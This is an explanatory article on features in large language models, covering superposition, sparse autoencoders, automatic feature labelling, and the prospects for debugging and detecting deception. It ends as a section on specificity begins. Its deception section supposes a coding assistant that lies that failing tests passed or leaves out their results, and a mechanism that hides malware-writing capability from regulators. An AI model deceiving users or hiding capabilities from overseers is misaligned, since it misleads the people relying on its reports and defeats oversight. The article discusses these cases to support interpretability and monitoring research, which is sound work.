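# Features inside large language models: what they are, how they form and activate, and what they offer for debugging and detecting deception

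## What a feature is, and the two reasons given for studying it

A feature is a pattern in a large language model's internal activity that represents something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in code, or the plural form of a noun. Large language models are the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous amounts of writing. Developers design the training procedure but don't specify what the network should represent internally, and its internal state is a long list of unlabeled numbers. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers do, and since about 2020 features have gradually replaced single neurons as their main unit of analysis.

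Researchers hope that studying features will let them trace a model's faults to an internal cause and repair them there, and tell when a model is deliberately deceiving someone. Whether features can serve either purpose depends a good deal on the definition of a feature, which is less settled than everyday use of the word suggests.

### How a transformer handles text

Most current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each token's list at a given layer is called its activation vector.

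A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can take in something from the noun that "it" refers to. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately, and researchers often credit it with retrieving facts. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes an update and adds it, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out (leaving aside a rescaling step):

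vector after a layer = vector before it + attention update + MLP update

The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus every update so far, so whatever layer 5 adds is still there at layer 30 unless an update in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

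Neurons sit inside the MLP. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a grid of learned weights, which gives a longer list of numbers, and then applies a simple function to each number separately (in the original design, one that turns negative numbers into zero). Each resulting number is the output of one neuron. The residual stream is also a list of numbers, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could scramble its axes, undo the scrambling in the weights that come next, and end up with an identical model. There is therefore no reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream to have a meaning of its own. A single neuron may have one, because the MLP's function acts on each entry separately.

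### Why single neurons make poor units

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues thought that single-meaning neurons were rare in large language models, and more recent work has not overturned that. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, still treat widespread polysemanticity as the basic obstacle to explaining models neuron by neuron.

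Barez and colleagues set a stricter test than responding to several things. They call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each make it strongly active and changing its output alters the model's behaviour on both. Someone who sees the citations-and-Korean neuron activate cannot tell which concept caused it, and switching it off to stop a fault with citations may damage the model's Korean.

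One explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, is superposition, the storing of more features than a network has dimensions. But Bricken and colleagues also give a small calculation in which a neuron takes on two meanings without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and its text contains four equally common situations (A, B, C and D), each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token correctly but otherwise has to guess among three. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model can always narrow the choice to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings. This suggests that polysemantic neurons are more an ordinary result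 of learning to predict text than a defect that better engineering would remove.

### A feature as a direction

If one concept is spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts, it makes sense to study combinations of neurons. A particular mix of entries in an activation vector defines a direction in activation space, and most researchers take a feature to be such a direction.

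A toy case with three dimensions shows how the reading works (real vectors have thousands). Say that a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its length is 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. At some token the model holds the activation vector (3, 4, 1). To find how strongly the feature is present, multiply the entries pairwise and add them up:

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5

The feature activation is 5. Subtracting five times the direction from the vector leaves (0, 0, 1), which this feature does not account for but other features may. Suppose a different token has the vector (5, 0, 1). Its first entry is larger, but the feature activation is only 0.6 × 5 = 3. Someone who looked only at the first entry would wrongly conclude that the feature was more active on the second token.

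With many features, Bricken and colleagues write an activation vector as approximately the sum of a fixed offset and each feature's direction multiplied by its activation. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature's activation as a single number measuring how strongly a pattern is present in an input. The simple multiplication above is exact only when the directions are at right angles to one another. Otherwise, each feature's reading includes a small contribution from other features whose directions overlap with its own.

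Adding a feature's direction to the vector also raises the feature's activation. For example, adding twice the direction to (3, 4, 1) gives (4.2, 5.6, 1) and raises the activation from 5 to 7. Researchers do this inside running models to see how the output changes, and they call it steering.

One way to find the direction is to start with a property and look for it using a probe. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled examples (such as sentences marked true or false) to read one property from a layer's activation vectors. If the probe scores well on new examples, the property is readable at that layer, though the model may not use it.

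The other way is to start with the activations and use an algorithm to find candidate directions, which people then name. Sparse autoencoders are one such algorithm. They are small networks that reconstruct activation vectors from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

How much of a model consists of directions is an open question. Word vectors gave early support for the idea. Elhage and colleagues point to directions for male against female and singular against plural, and to the well-known result that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates two claims that people often conflate. Smith thinks there is considerable evidence that many features are directions. He considers it speculative that all or nearly all of them are, and argues that many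 successes with the easy cases do little to establish it. Barez and colleagues, writing two years later, also treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation and cite counterexamples.

### What people mean by the word

A direction is only half of a definition, because any vector at all points in some direction. What makes some directions features and others not? *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) remarks that the term began without a unified formal definition. Elhage and colleagues were candid about this and tried out three candidates:

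- A feature is any function of the input. This leaves nothing out, and that is the trouble with it. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, and the definition cannot tell them apart.
- A feature is a property of the input that humans can interpret. This excludes the mixtures but also too much else. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, relied on some chemical structure that no chemist had yet understood, it would seem odd to deny that it had a feature for it.
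- A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Detectors for curves qualify, since they turn up in one capable vision model after another, and so might the unknown chemical structure.

Elhage and colleagues wrote with the large-network definition in mind, while admitting that it is slightly circular and that they were not attached to it. Smith objects more fundamentally that the definition assumes the world comes divided into "properties of the input", and that a big enough network would represent each one separately. He gives two cases that don't fit well. A network might keep an internal counter, like the variable that counts a program's passes through a loop, which plays a clear part in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the text. A network might also move knights correctly in chess without having a feature for the rule, because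 its knowledge of the rule is tacit, held in a collection of circuits and habits and not represented explicitly anywhere. If knowledge can be tacit in this way, so can a fault, and a complete catalogue of features would not include it.

Smith also asks how finely a model's features should be divided. Suppose that a model deals with shapes that are red, blue or green, and round, triangular or square. Six features can describe it, three for colour and three for shape. A method with room for more entries could equally well return nine, one for each combination, and with enough room it could return one for every example the model has processed. These lists all describe the same examples, but their entries range from variables that the network computes with to memorised cases. A tester can use the nine-entry list to check the model's behaviour case by case, but the finer lists are a poor guide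 to cases they don't include, such as a yellow circle. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suggest giving up the search for the single true division and asking instead which division supports the explanation, prediction or intervention that someone wants. That seems right for practical work, though it means that any claim to have found "the feature for X" is relative to a method and a purpose.

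Another confusion is about where features are. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a 2024 post by the philosopher Iwan Williams, collects passages from well-known papers that treat features sometimes as parts of the network, connected by weights, and sometimes as parts of the world, detected by neurons. The standard distinction in philosophy of mind is between the vehicle, which is the thing inside the system that does the representing (here a neuron or a direction), and the content, which is what it represents (such as dog heads or a famous bridge). Finding a vehicle and establishing its content require separate evidence, and mistakes tend to occur in establishing the content.

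Much recent work uses the word even more narrowly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, calls the units of its sparse autoencoder "features", and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explicitly adopts this usage. "Dictionary feature" is a safer name, because an entry in a learned dictionary may not correspond to anything the model uses. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, goes further and uses "feature" for any subspace of the activation space, so researchers must then find out whether a given feature is meaningful.

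Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept. Its activation must predict the presence or expression of the concept, and it must be causally relevant to it. The structure may be a direction but need not be. The concept must be a distinct and reusable unit of information, but humans need not have a word for it, so Smith's loop counter might qualify. The definition excludes directions that a probe can read but that have no effect on what the model does, as well as directions that change behaviour when someone alters their activation but whose ordinary activity tracks no concept.

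This definition is the most useful one for practical work, because monitoring depends on prediction and repair depends on causation. But it does not guarantee that a feature is the model's only representation of a behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, which means declining a harmful request. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, but the model may also represent refusal in places and forms that nobody has found.

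### What debugging requires

Many of the best-known papers on features come from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic began its 2024 announcement of the findings on Claude 3 Sonnet with the problem that models are hard to trust because people can see the prompt and the reply but not why the model gave that reply. Bricken and colleagues had already listed what a good set of features would let researchers do, such as show that a network used a given property of the text to produce a given output, or change the network's behaviour predictably by changing a few values. Williams's post likewise describes representations as explaining why a model fails.

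Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a treaty. To debug it, an engineer has to find what inside the model produced the error, then make a change that corrects the answer. The correction has to hold when the question is rephrased, and it should not affect answers about other treaties. Finding a feature that happens to be active on the wrong answer is only part of this work.

Joshi and colleagues grade the evidence on three levels, borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrated with refusal. Observation can show that refusals are readable from a layer's activations. Intervention can show that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested. A counterfactual concerns one particular occasion, such as what internal change would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a user tricked it into complying. Evidence at a lower level is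 not enough to support a claim at a higher one. Debugging a single bad output requires answering a counterfactual question, and a repair requires more, because an answer for one prompt may not hold for others.

Success at one of these steps does not guarantee success at the next. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which a probe detects a property accurately, but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour. In another, switching off a component suppresses a behaviour on the test set, but the result does not hold up well on different inputs. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally confirmed mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, since researchers may have found only one of several mechanisms that produce it. A convincing debugging result therefore has to connect the output to a cause, and the cause to a repair that works on inputs not used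 to find that repair.

### What detecting deception requires

The second hope is that features will help detect deception. Anthropic suggested in its announcement that they might help monitor systems for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the user. Williams and colleagues trace the same idea to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and to a 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. That review proposed monitoring internal representations to catch sabotage or deception before a model's release. Barez and colleagues list detecting hidden intent, such as deception, among the purposes for which looking inside a model is most needed.

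Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. Lying is narrower in one way, because it requires stating something the speaker does not believe. A person can deceive without lying, by leaving something out or by making a feint in sport, and can also say something false without lying or deceiving, in a joke, in fiction or by mistake.

A coding assistant might tell its user that all the tests passed when two of them failed. If it misread the log and represents the tests as having passed, it has made an honest error. If it represents them as having failed but says they passed so that the user will accept the work, it is lying to the user and deceiving them. If the user asked it to play a dishonest contractor in a story, the statement is false but deceives nobody. The assistant can use the same words in all three cases. It could also deceive the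 user with a true statement, by saying only that it ran the full test suite and leaving out the result so that the user will accept the work.

Telling these cases apart requires evidence both of what the model represents as true and of what it is trying to make someone believe. The first kind distinguishes the misread log from the lie. We need the second to distinguish the lie from the story, because in both of those the model represents the tests as having failed while writing that they passed.

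Many philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs or intentions in the relevant sense. One response is to weaken the definition and count a model as deceptive if its outputs reliably mislead people. Williams and colleagues observe that this undercuts the reason for looking inside the model, which was that its inner states matter. The alternative is to look for states that function like beliefs and intentions. There has been some progress on beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that a readable truth signal is not a belief unless the system uses it to drive behaviour that fits its content, and later experimenters added interventions to check for this. Work on intentions is much less developed. Williams and colleagues say the difference between representing something as true and aiming to make it true is important and under-investigated in these models.

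A feature with a suggestive name does not establish that the model is deceiving anyone, or that a mechanism for concealment should be removed. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature that activates on a novel about a con man may represent deception, but its activity does not show whether the model is deceiving its reader. A detector for concealment would have a different problem, because some concealment is appropriate. Williams and colleagues imagine three mechanisms that withhold information, of which only the first calls for removal: one hides a capacity for writing malware from regulators, one keeps back the home addresses of public figures, and one declines to diagnose chest pain and sends the user to emergency care.

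Detecting deception is also harder in practice than debugging, because debugging starts from an output that somebody already knows is wrong. A deception detector has to pick out deceptive outputs that look fine from a great many that are fine, so it needs to catch the real cases while raising few false alarms.

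## Theory: how a network can hold more features than it has neurons

Tracing a fault to a feature, or monitoring one linked to deception, depends on how the model stores its features. Most researchers start from the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) splits this hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every feature lies along a single line in activation space, and the second is that an activation vector is the sum of a few active features from a much larger set. Under the hypothesis, the computation that produces a feature can still be complex. For example, a model may take many nonlinear steps to work out whether a sentence is sarcastic, then represent the result by adding some amount of one direction to the vector.

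Elhage and colleagues argue that networks would naturally come to represent features as directions. Most of the arithmetic in a network is multiplying and adding, and a neuron outputs a larger number the more closely its input matches its pattern of weights. Any neuron in the next layer can therefore pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is stored as a direction. Later layers would need extra steps to recover a feature stored in a more complicated way.

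A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions that are all at right angles to one another, so a model whose vectors have 10,000 entries could keep only 10,000 features completely separate. That seems too few. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with only modest public profiles, including several of the paper's authors, even though such people presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in the extra features by giving them directions that are almost at right angles.

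### Room for almost perpendicular directions

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two directions picked at random in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, which is 0.58 in three dimensions but only 0.01 in 10,000. So random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If cosines up to some small number δ are tolerable, n dimensions can hold at least e^(Cnδ²) directions, where C is a constant. Doubling n squares that lower bound.

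But the network also has to read the features back. Overlapping directions give small false readings, which researchers call interference, and these add up if many features are active at once. For their toy models, Elhage and colleagues borrow a much lower ceiling from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero list of numbers from a shorter one. If each feature is active a fraction p of the time, the number of recoverable features is at most proportional to

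dimensions ÷ (p × ln(1/p))

The maximum number of features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, but it depends heavily on p, the fraction of the time each feature is active. Lowering p from 30% to 1% raises the maximum about eightfold.

### The toy model

To see whether training actually produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

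h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a grid of learned weights, and its column Wᵢ is the direction for feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the same grid turned on its side, reads each feature back from h. The bias b adds a fixed number to each reading, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over features and examples, where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. Before ReLU, the reading for feature i is

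|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

with the sum running over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the second is the interference.

Without ReLU, the model never gains by storing more than m features. The benefit of each extra feature is smaller than the interference it causes, so the model keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. ReLU changes this tradeoff by removing some of the interference. When only one feature is active, ReLU sets any negative interference on the others to zero. A negative bias can push small positive interference below zero, so that ReLU removes it too.

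The simplest case has two features and a single number to store them in. One feature is assigned the direction +1 and the other −1. If only the first is active, the reading for the second is negative, ReLU turns it into zero, and both readings are correct. If both are fully active, they cancel out and both readings are zero. This works well only if the two features rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with two dimensions on five features of differing importance. When all five features were always active, the model represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites and left out the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. In a model with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features went into superposition first.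 The best arrangement changes abruptly as sparsity rises, and features also shift abruptly during training.

### Five features in a plane

In the pentagon arrangement, five equally important features have directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart around a circle. The cosine between neighbouring directions is 0.31, and the cosine between directions two corners apart is −0.81.

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its reading is 1.00. Its neighbours, features 2 and 5, each read 0.31 although they are inactive, and features 3 and 4 each read −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 removes the other two false readings but also lowers the true one to 0.69. The outputs with this bias are as follows.

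| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can repair the loss of signal in the first row by lengthening every direction to about 1.2 and setting the bias to −0.45, which brings the true reading back to 1 and keeps the false ones at zero. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models do something similar, with a slight negative bias and rescaled weights. The reading for a weakly active feature is still too low, and the bias may reduce it to zero.

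The bias does not fix the last row, where features 1 and 3 are both present. Each has a value of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias pushes below zero, so the output misses both. Feature 2 is absent, but it lies between them and picks up 0.31 from each. The bias lowers that total from 0.62 to 0.31, so feature 2 still appears in the output.

This matters more when features are often active together. If each of the five is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together about 0.1% of the time. If each is active 30% of the time, this rises to about 47%. Even among inputs with at least one active feature, two or more are active about 2% of the time in the first case and 57% in the second.

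A monitor that reads a single direction has this problem too. In the pentagon, a detector for feature 2 would raise a false alarm whenever features 1 and 3 occurred together. Real models have thousands of dimensions and much smaller overlaps, so one pair of features would rarely be enough to cause a false alarm. But a modest reading on a "deception" direction could still be the sum of many small contributions from features unrelated to deception.

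### What the theory predicts, and what it takes for granted

If superposition occurs in real models, most neurons should respond to a mixture of things, with rare and unimportant features sharing neurons and a few important ones perhaps getting a neuron to themselves. Elhage and colleagues drew a more specific prediction from a second toy model, in which they trained 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse, the network computed a useful approximation even though the features shared neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron appears to have a single meaning if one looks only at its strongest activations, but its weaker activations reveal several. Earlier researchers had noticed this pattern in language models.

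As superposition formed, the toy models also became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. Elhage and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that superposition causes adversarial examples in practice, because there are other explanations. They expect superposition to occur in real networks but are much less sure that the tidy geometry will. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, which makes a bug unlikely but doesn't show which findings apply to real networks.

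The theory also explains why a complete list of a model's features is hard to get. Without superposition, researchers could find one feature's direction, remove it and look for the next, but with it, removing one direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say with confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive anyone, and they thought a complete list would help a great deal. They expected the list to include deception, because a model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour too, and they hoped to check what the deception features connect to.

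The toy model can't show that language models have features, because the experimenters supplied the features themselves. They decided how many there were, made each one a single number, made them sparse and, in the main experiments, made them independent. The results then showed how a network would store features like these. That is good evidence that superposition is possible and useful, but rather weak evidence about what real networks store.

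Independence is the easiest of these assumptions to doubt, since "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together. Elhage and colleagues tested some correlated features and found that the model gave them perpendicular directions if it could and otherwise put them close together. In the pentagon, closeness helps because the model can read two neighbouring features correctly when both are active.

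Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, extended this work by training the same kind of network on real word patterns. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. When words were correlated, interference was often useful. The direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", and ReLU corrected the errors this overlap caused. Related words formed clusters, especially when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. Researchers had seen similar clusters in real language models, but the original theory, which emphasised keeping features apart, did not explain them.

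The directions for the twelve months also formed a circle, in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle when they analysed the word counts without any network, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same texts. A circle inside a model may therefore reflect patterns in its training text, and does not by itself show that the model uses it to reason about the calendar.

### Weekdays in a circle

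Circular representations are a problem for the claim that every feature lies along one line. If a model stored the days of the week on a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be the farthest apart, even though Monday follows Sunday. On a circle, each day is next to the days before and after it, and "two days later" is the same rotation from any starting day.

Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. Points spread across a plane might come from two separate features, so the team calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because they vary independently, and a list of dog breeds fails because a dog has only one breed. The weekday circle comes much closer to passing, but real data never satisfy the definition exactly,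 so the researchers had to use graded scores.

The researchers found circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They then tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers changed the day's position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire vector from a question about the other day. So the plane containing the circle carries nearly all the information about the day that the models use here. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 right despite having the circles, so the circles alone are not enough for a model to do this arithmetic.

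Engels and colleagues found few other examples they could interpret, and they weren't sure whether such features are rare or their method missed them. They also found that "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

More recent evidence is against that. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with clock times. Times of day moved the representation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering the model halfway to the next day changed its predicted train departure time by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a separate "late–early" direction, outside the plane of the circle, changed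 it by one to two hours.

The researchers also steered the model around the circle in equal steps from an early layer. Each step changed the later layers and the output little near a day and much more in the gaps between days, as if the model were switching between seven states. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, its representation moved from one of them towards the centre of the circle rather than into the gap. They caution that weekdays are already discrete, so a concept like colour might behave differently, and that nobody fully understands why models have these insensitive regions around each day.

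### Can a circle be many linear features?

Defenders of linear features reply that the weekday circle is still linear in one sense, because it lies in a flat plane, where two perpendicular directions and two numbers describe every point on it. Engels and colleagues accept part of this reply. But neither number means anything on its own. "Tuesday" is a particular combination of the two, so an engineer who steered only one of them would change only part of the concept.

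The other redescription uses seven directions, one for each day. Neighbouring days on an evenly spaced circle have a cosine of 0.62, so Tuesday's direction gives a strong false reading on a Monday. But if only one day is active at a time, a large enough negative bias removes the false readings, just as in the pentagon. The findings of Gupta and colleagues fit this description well, though a list of seven separate features leaves out the order of the days, which is encoded in the angles between the directions.

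Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what we count as features. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute by finding curved shapes, since enough straight directions can always approximate a curve. A better test is to intervene on the representation and see which description predicts the result. For weekdays, seven directions predict it at least as well as a continuous ring. A quantity that actually varies smoothly would be a harder case.

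Sparse autoencoders may also miss rare features because they use many of their dictionary entries on common curved ones. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an autoencoder as having a fixed number of entries to divide among a model's features. An on-off feature needs one entry and gains nothing from more. A circular feature can use dozens, each covering a shorter arc, and every extra entry lowers the autoencoder's loss a little. If a curved feature is common enough, adding another entry for it may lower the loss more than giving that entry to a rare feature.

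The outcome depends on two rates. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature with n entries falls as 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features captured grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller, curved features take a growing share of the entries, and the fraction that go to new features shrinks towards zero. In one simulation, a single curved feature took so many entries that a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features. This would make deception harder to detect, since a feature for deliberate concealment could easily be among the rare ones the dictionary misses.

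Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows how often real features occur or what shapes they have. Their calculation also assumes that different features occupy perpendicular spaces, which isn't the case in superposition. One of their experiments gives some reason for optimism, because the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra entries early on when points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle. The weekday circle seems to vary in both ways, since Engels and colleagues found that its radius varied with the strength of the activation, making the overall shape more like a cone.

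## Measurement: extracting features from a trained model

In the toy models of superposition, the experimenters knew the features because they had supplied them. Nobody knows the features of a real language model in advance, so researchers have to recover candidate features from its activation vectors alone. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers pick one place in the model, such as the residual stream at the middle layer, run a large body of text through the model, and save the activation vector at every token. They then train a separate, much simpler network on these vectors, leaving the language model unchanged.

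The first half of the new network, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into one feature activation for each entry in the dictionary:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights for entry i, and bᵢ is a learned bias. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the vector from the entries' directions dᵢ and a fixed offset c:

x′ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has numbers, so there are many ways to rebuild the same vector. The training loss selects among them:

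L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the activations, weighted by λ. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, which makes the autoencoder sparse. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lengthen the directions, shrink the activations to match, and reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

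Suppose activation vectors have only two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, for "blue", "square" and "blue square". Let λ be 1 and the offset zero. The model processes a blue square, and its activation vector is (3, 4). The encoder then computes the following.

| Entry | Direction | Encoder weights | Bias | Sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
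| Square | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Blue square | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 and the penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75. If the autoencoder used "blue" and "square" instead, their best values would be 2.5 and 3.5, giving a squared error of 0.5, a penalty of 6 and a loss of 6.5. Training therefore favours the single entry for the combination, even though the two simpler entries describe the same vector.

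An activation of 5 would have rebuilt the vector exactly, but the loss would have been 5, higher than 4.75. This kind of penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how active its features are, a problem called shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues believe shrinkage does significant harm. Newer designs avoid it by penalising the number of nonzero activations rather than their size, or by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

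### Scaling up

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Entries in dictionary | Dead entries | Live entries (approximate) |
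|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Dead entries are those that never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. With each dictionary, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The method scaled, but inefficiently, since the largest dictionary had eight times as many entries as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones.

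Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how common it was. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if its frequency in the training text was at least roughly one divided by the number of live entries. By that rule, a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live entries. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the full set, and that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take more computing power than training Claude had.

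*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). Most of these dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 entries, and the largest have about a million, all far fewer than the biggest Claude dictionary. But outside researchers can download them, and the set includes versions tuned on conversations. The Claude dictionaries were trained on ordinary text without chat transcripts, which is a limitation for studying how an assistant treats its users. McDougall and colleagues also penalised entries that were active too often, which eliminated every entry that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

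Research on the method continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 includes preliminary work on autoencoders that average over a whole turn of conversation. But Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the method's main developers, says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised fundamental research on such tools.

### How a feature gets its name

After training, each dictionary entry has a number but no description. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was entry 31,164,353 in the largest Claude dictionary. To name an entry, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, often with a random sample of passages that activate it weakly, and look for what they have in common.

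The obvious name for a feature is sometimes too narrow. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that activated on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. It also activated on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on code that divided by zero, but not on typing errors in English prose. They therefore named it "code error" rather than "typing error", though they suspected the model has many other features for other kinds of error.

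Nobody can describe millions of entries by hand, so researchers have language models do it. McDougall and colleagues gave a model some passages that activate an entry and some that don't, and asked it to describe the entry. In a later prompt, they gave a model only the description and a shuffled list of passages, and asked which ones activate the entry. The description scores well if the answers are right.

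Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored descriptions in this way for dictionaries of about 32,000 entries, using 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each entry. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, where guessing would score about 0.5. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. A typical automatic label is therefore informative but far from a definition, and someone who finds an alarming label in a public dictionary should read the passages behind it before drawing conclusions.

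### Specificity and sensitivity

A feature's label can be wrong because it has low specificity, low sensitivity, or both. Specificity is how reliably the labeled concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present.

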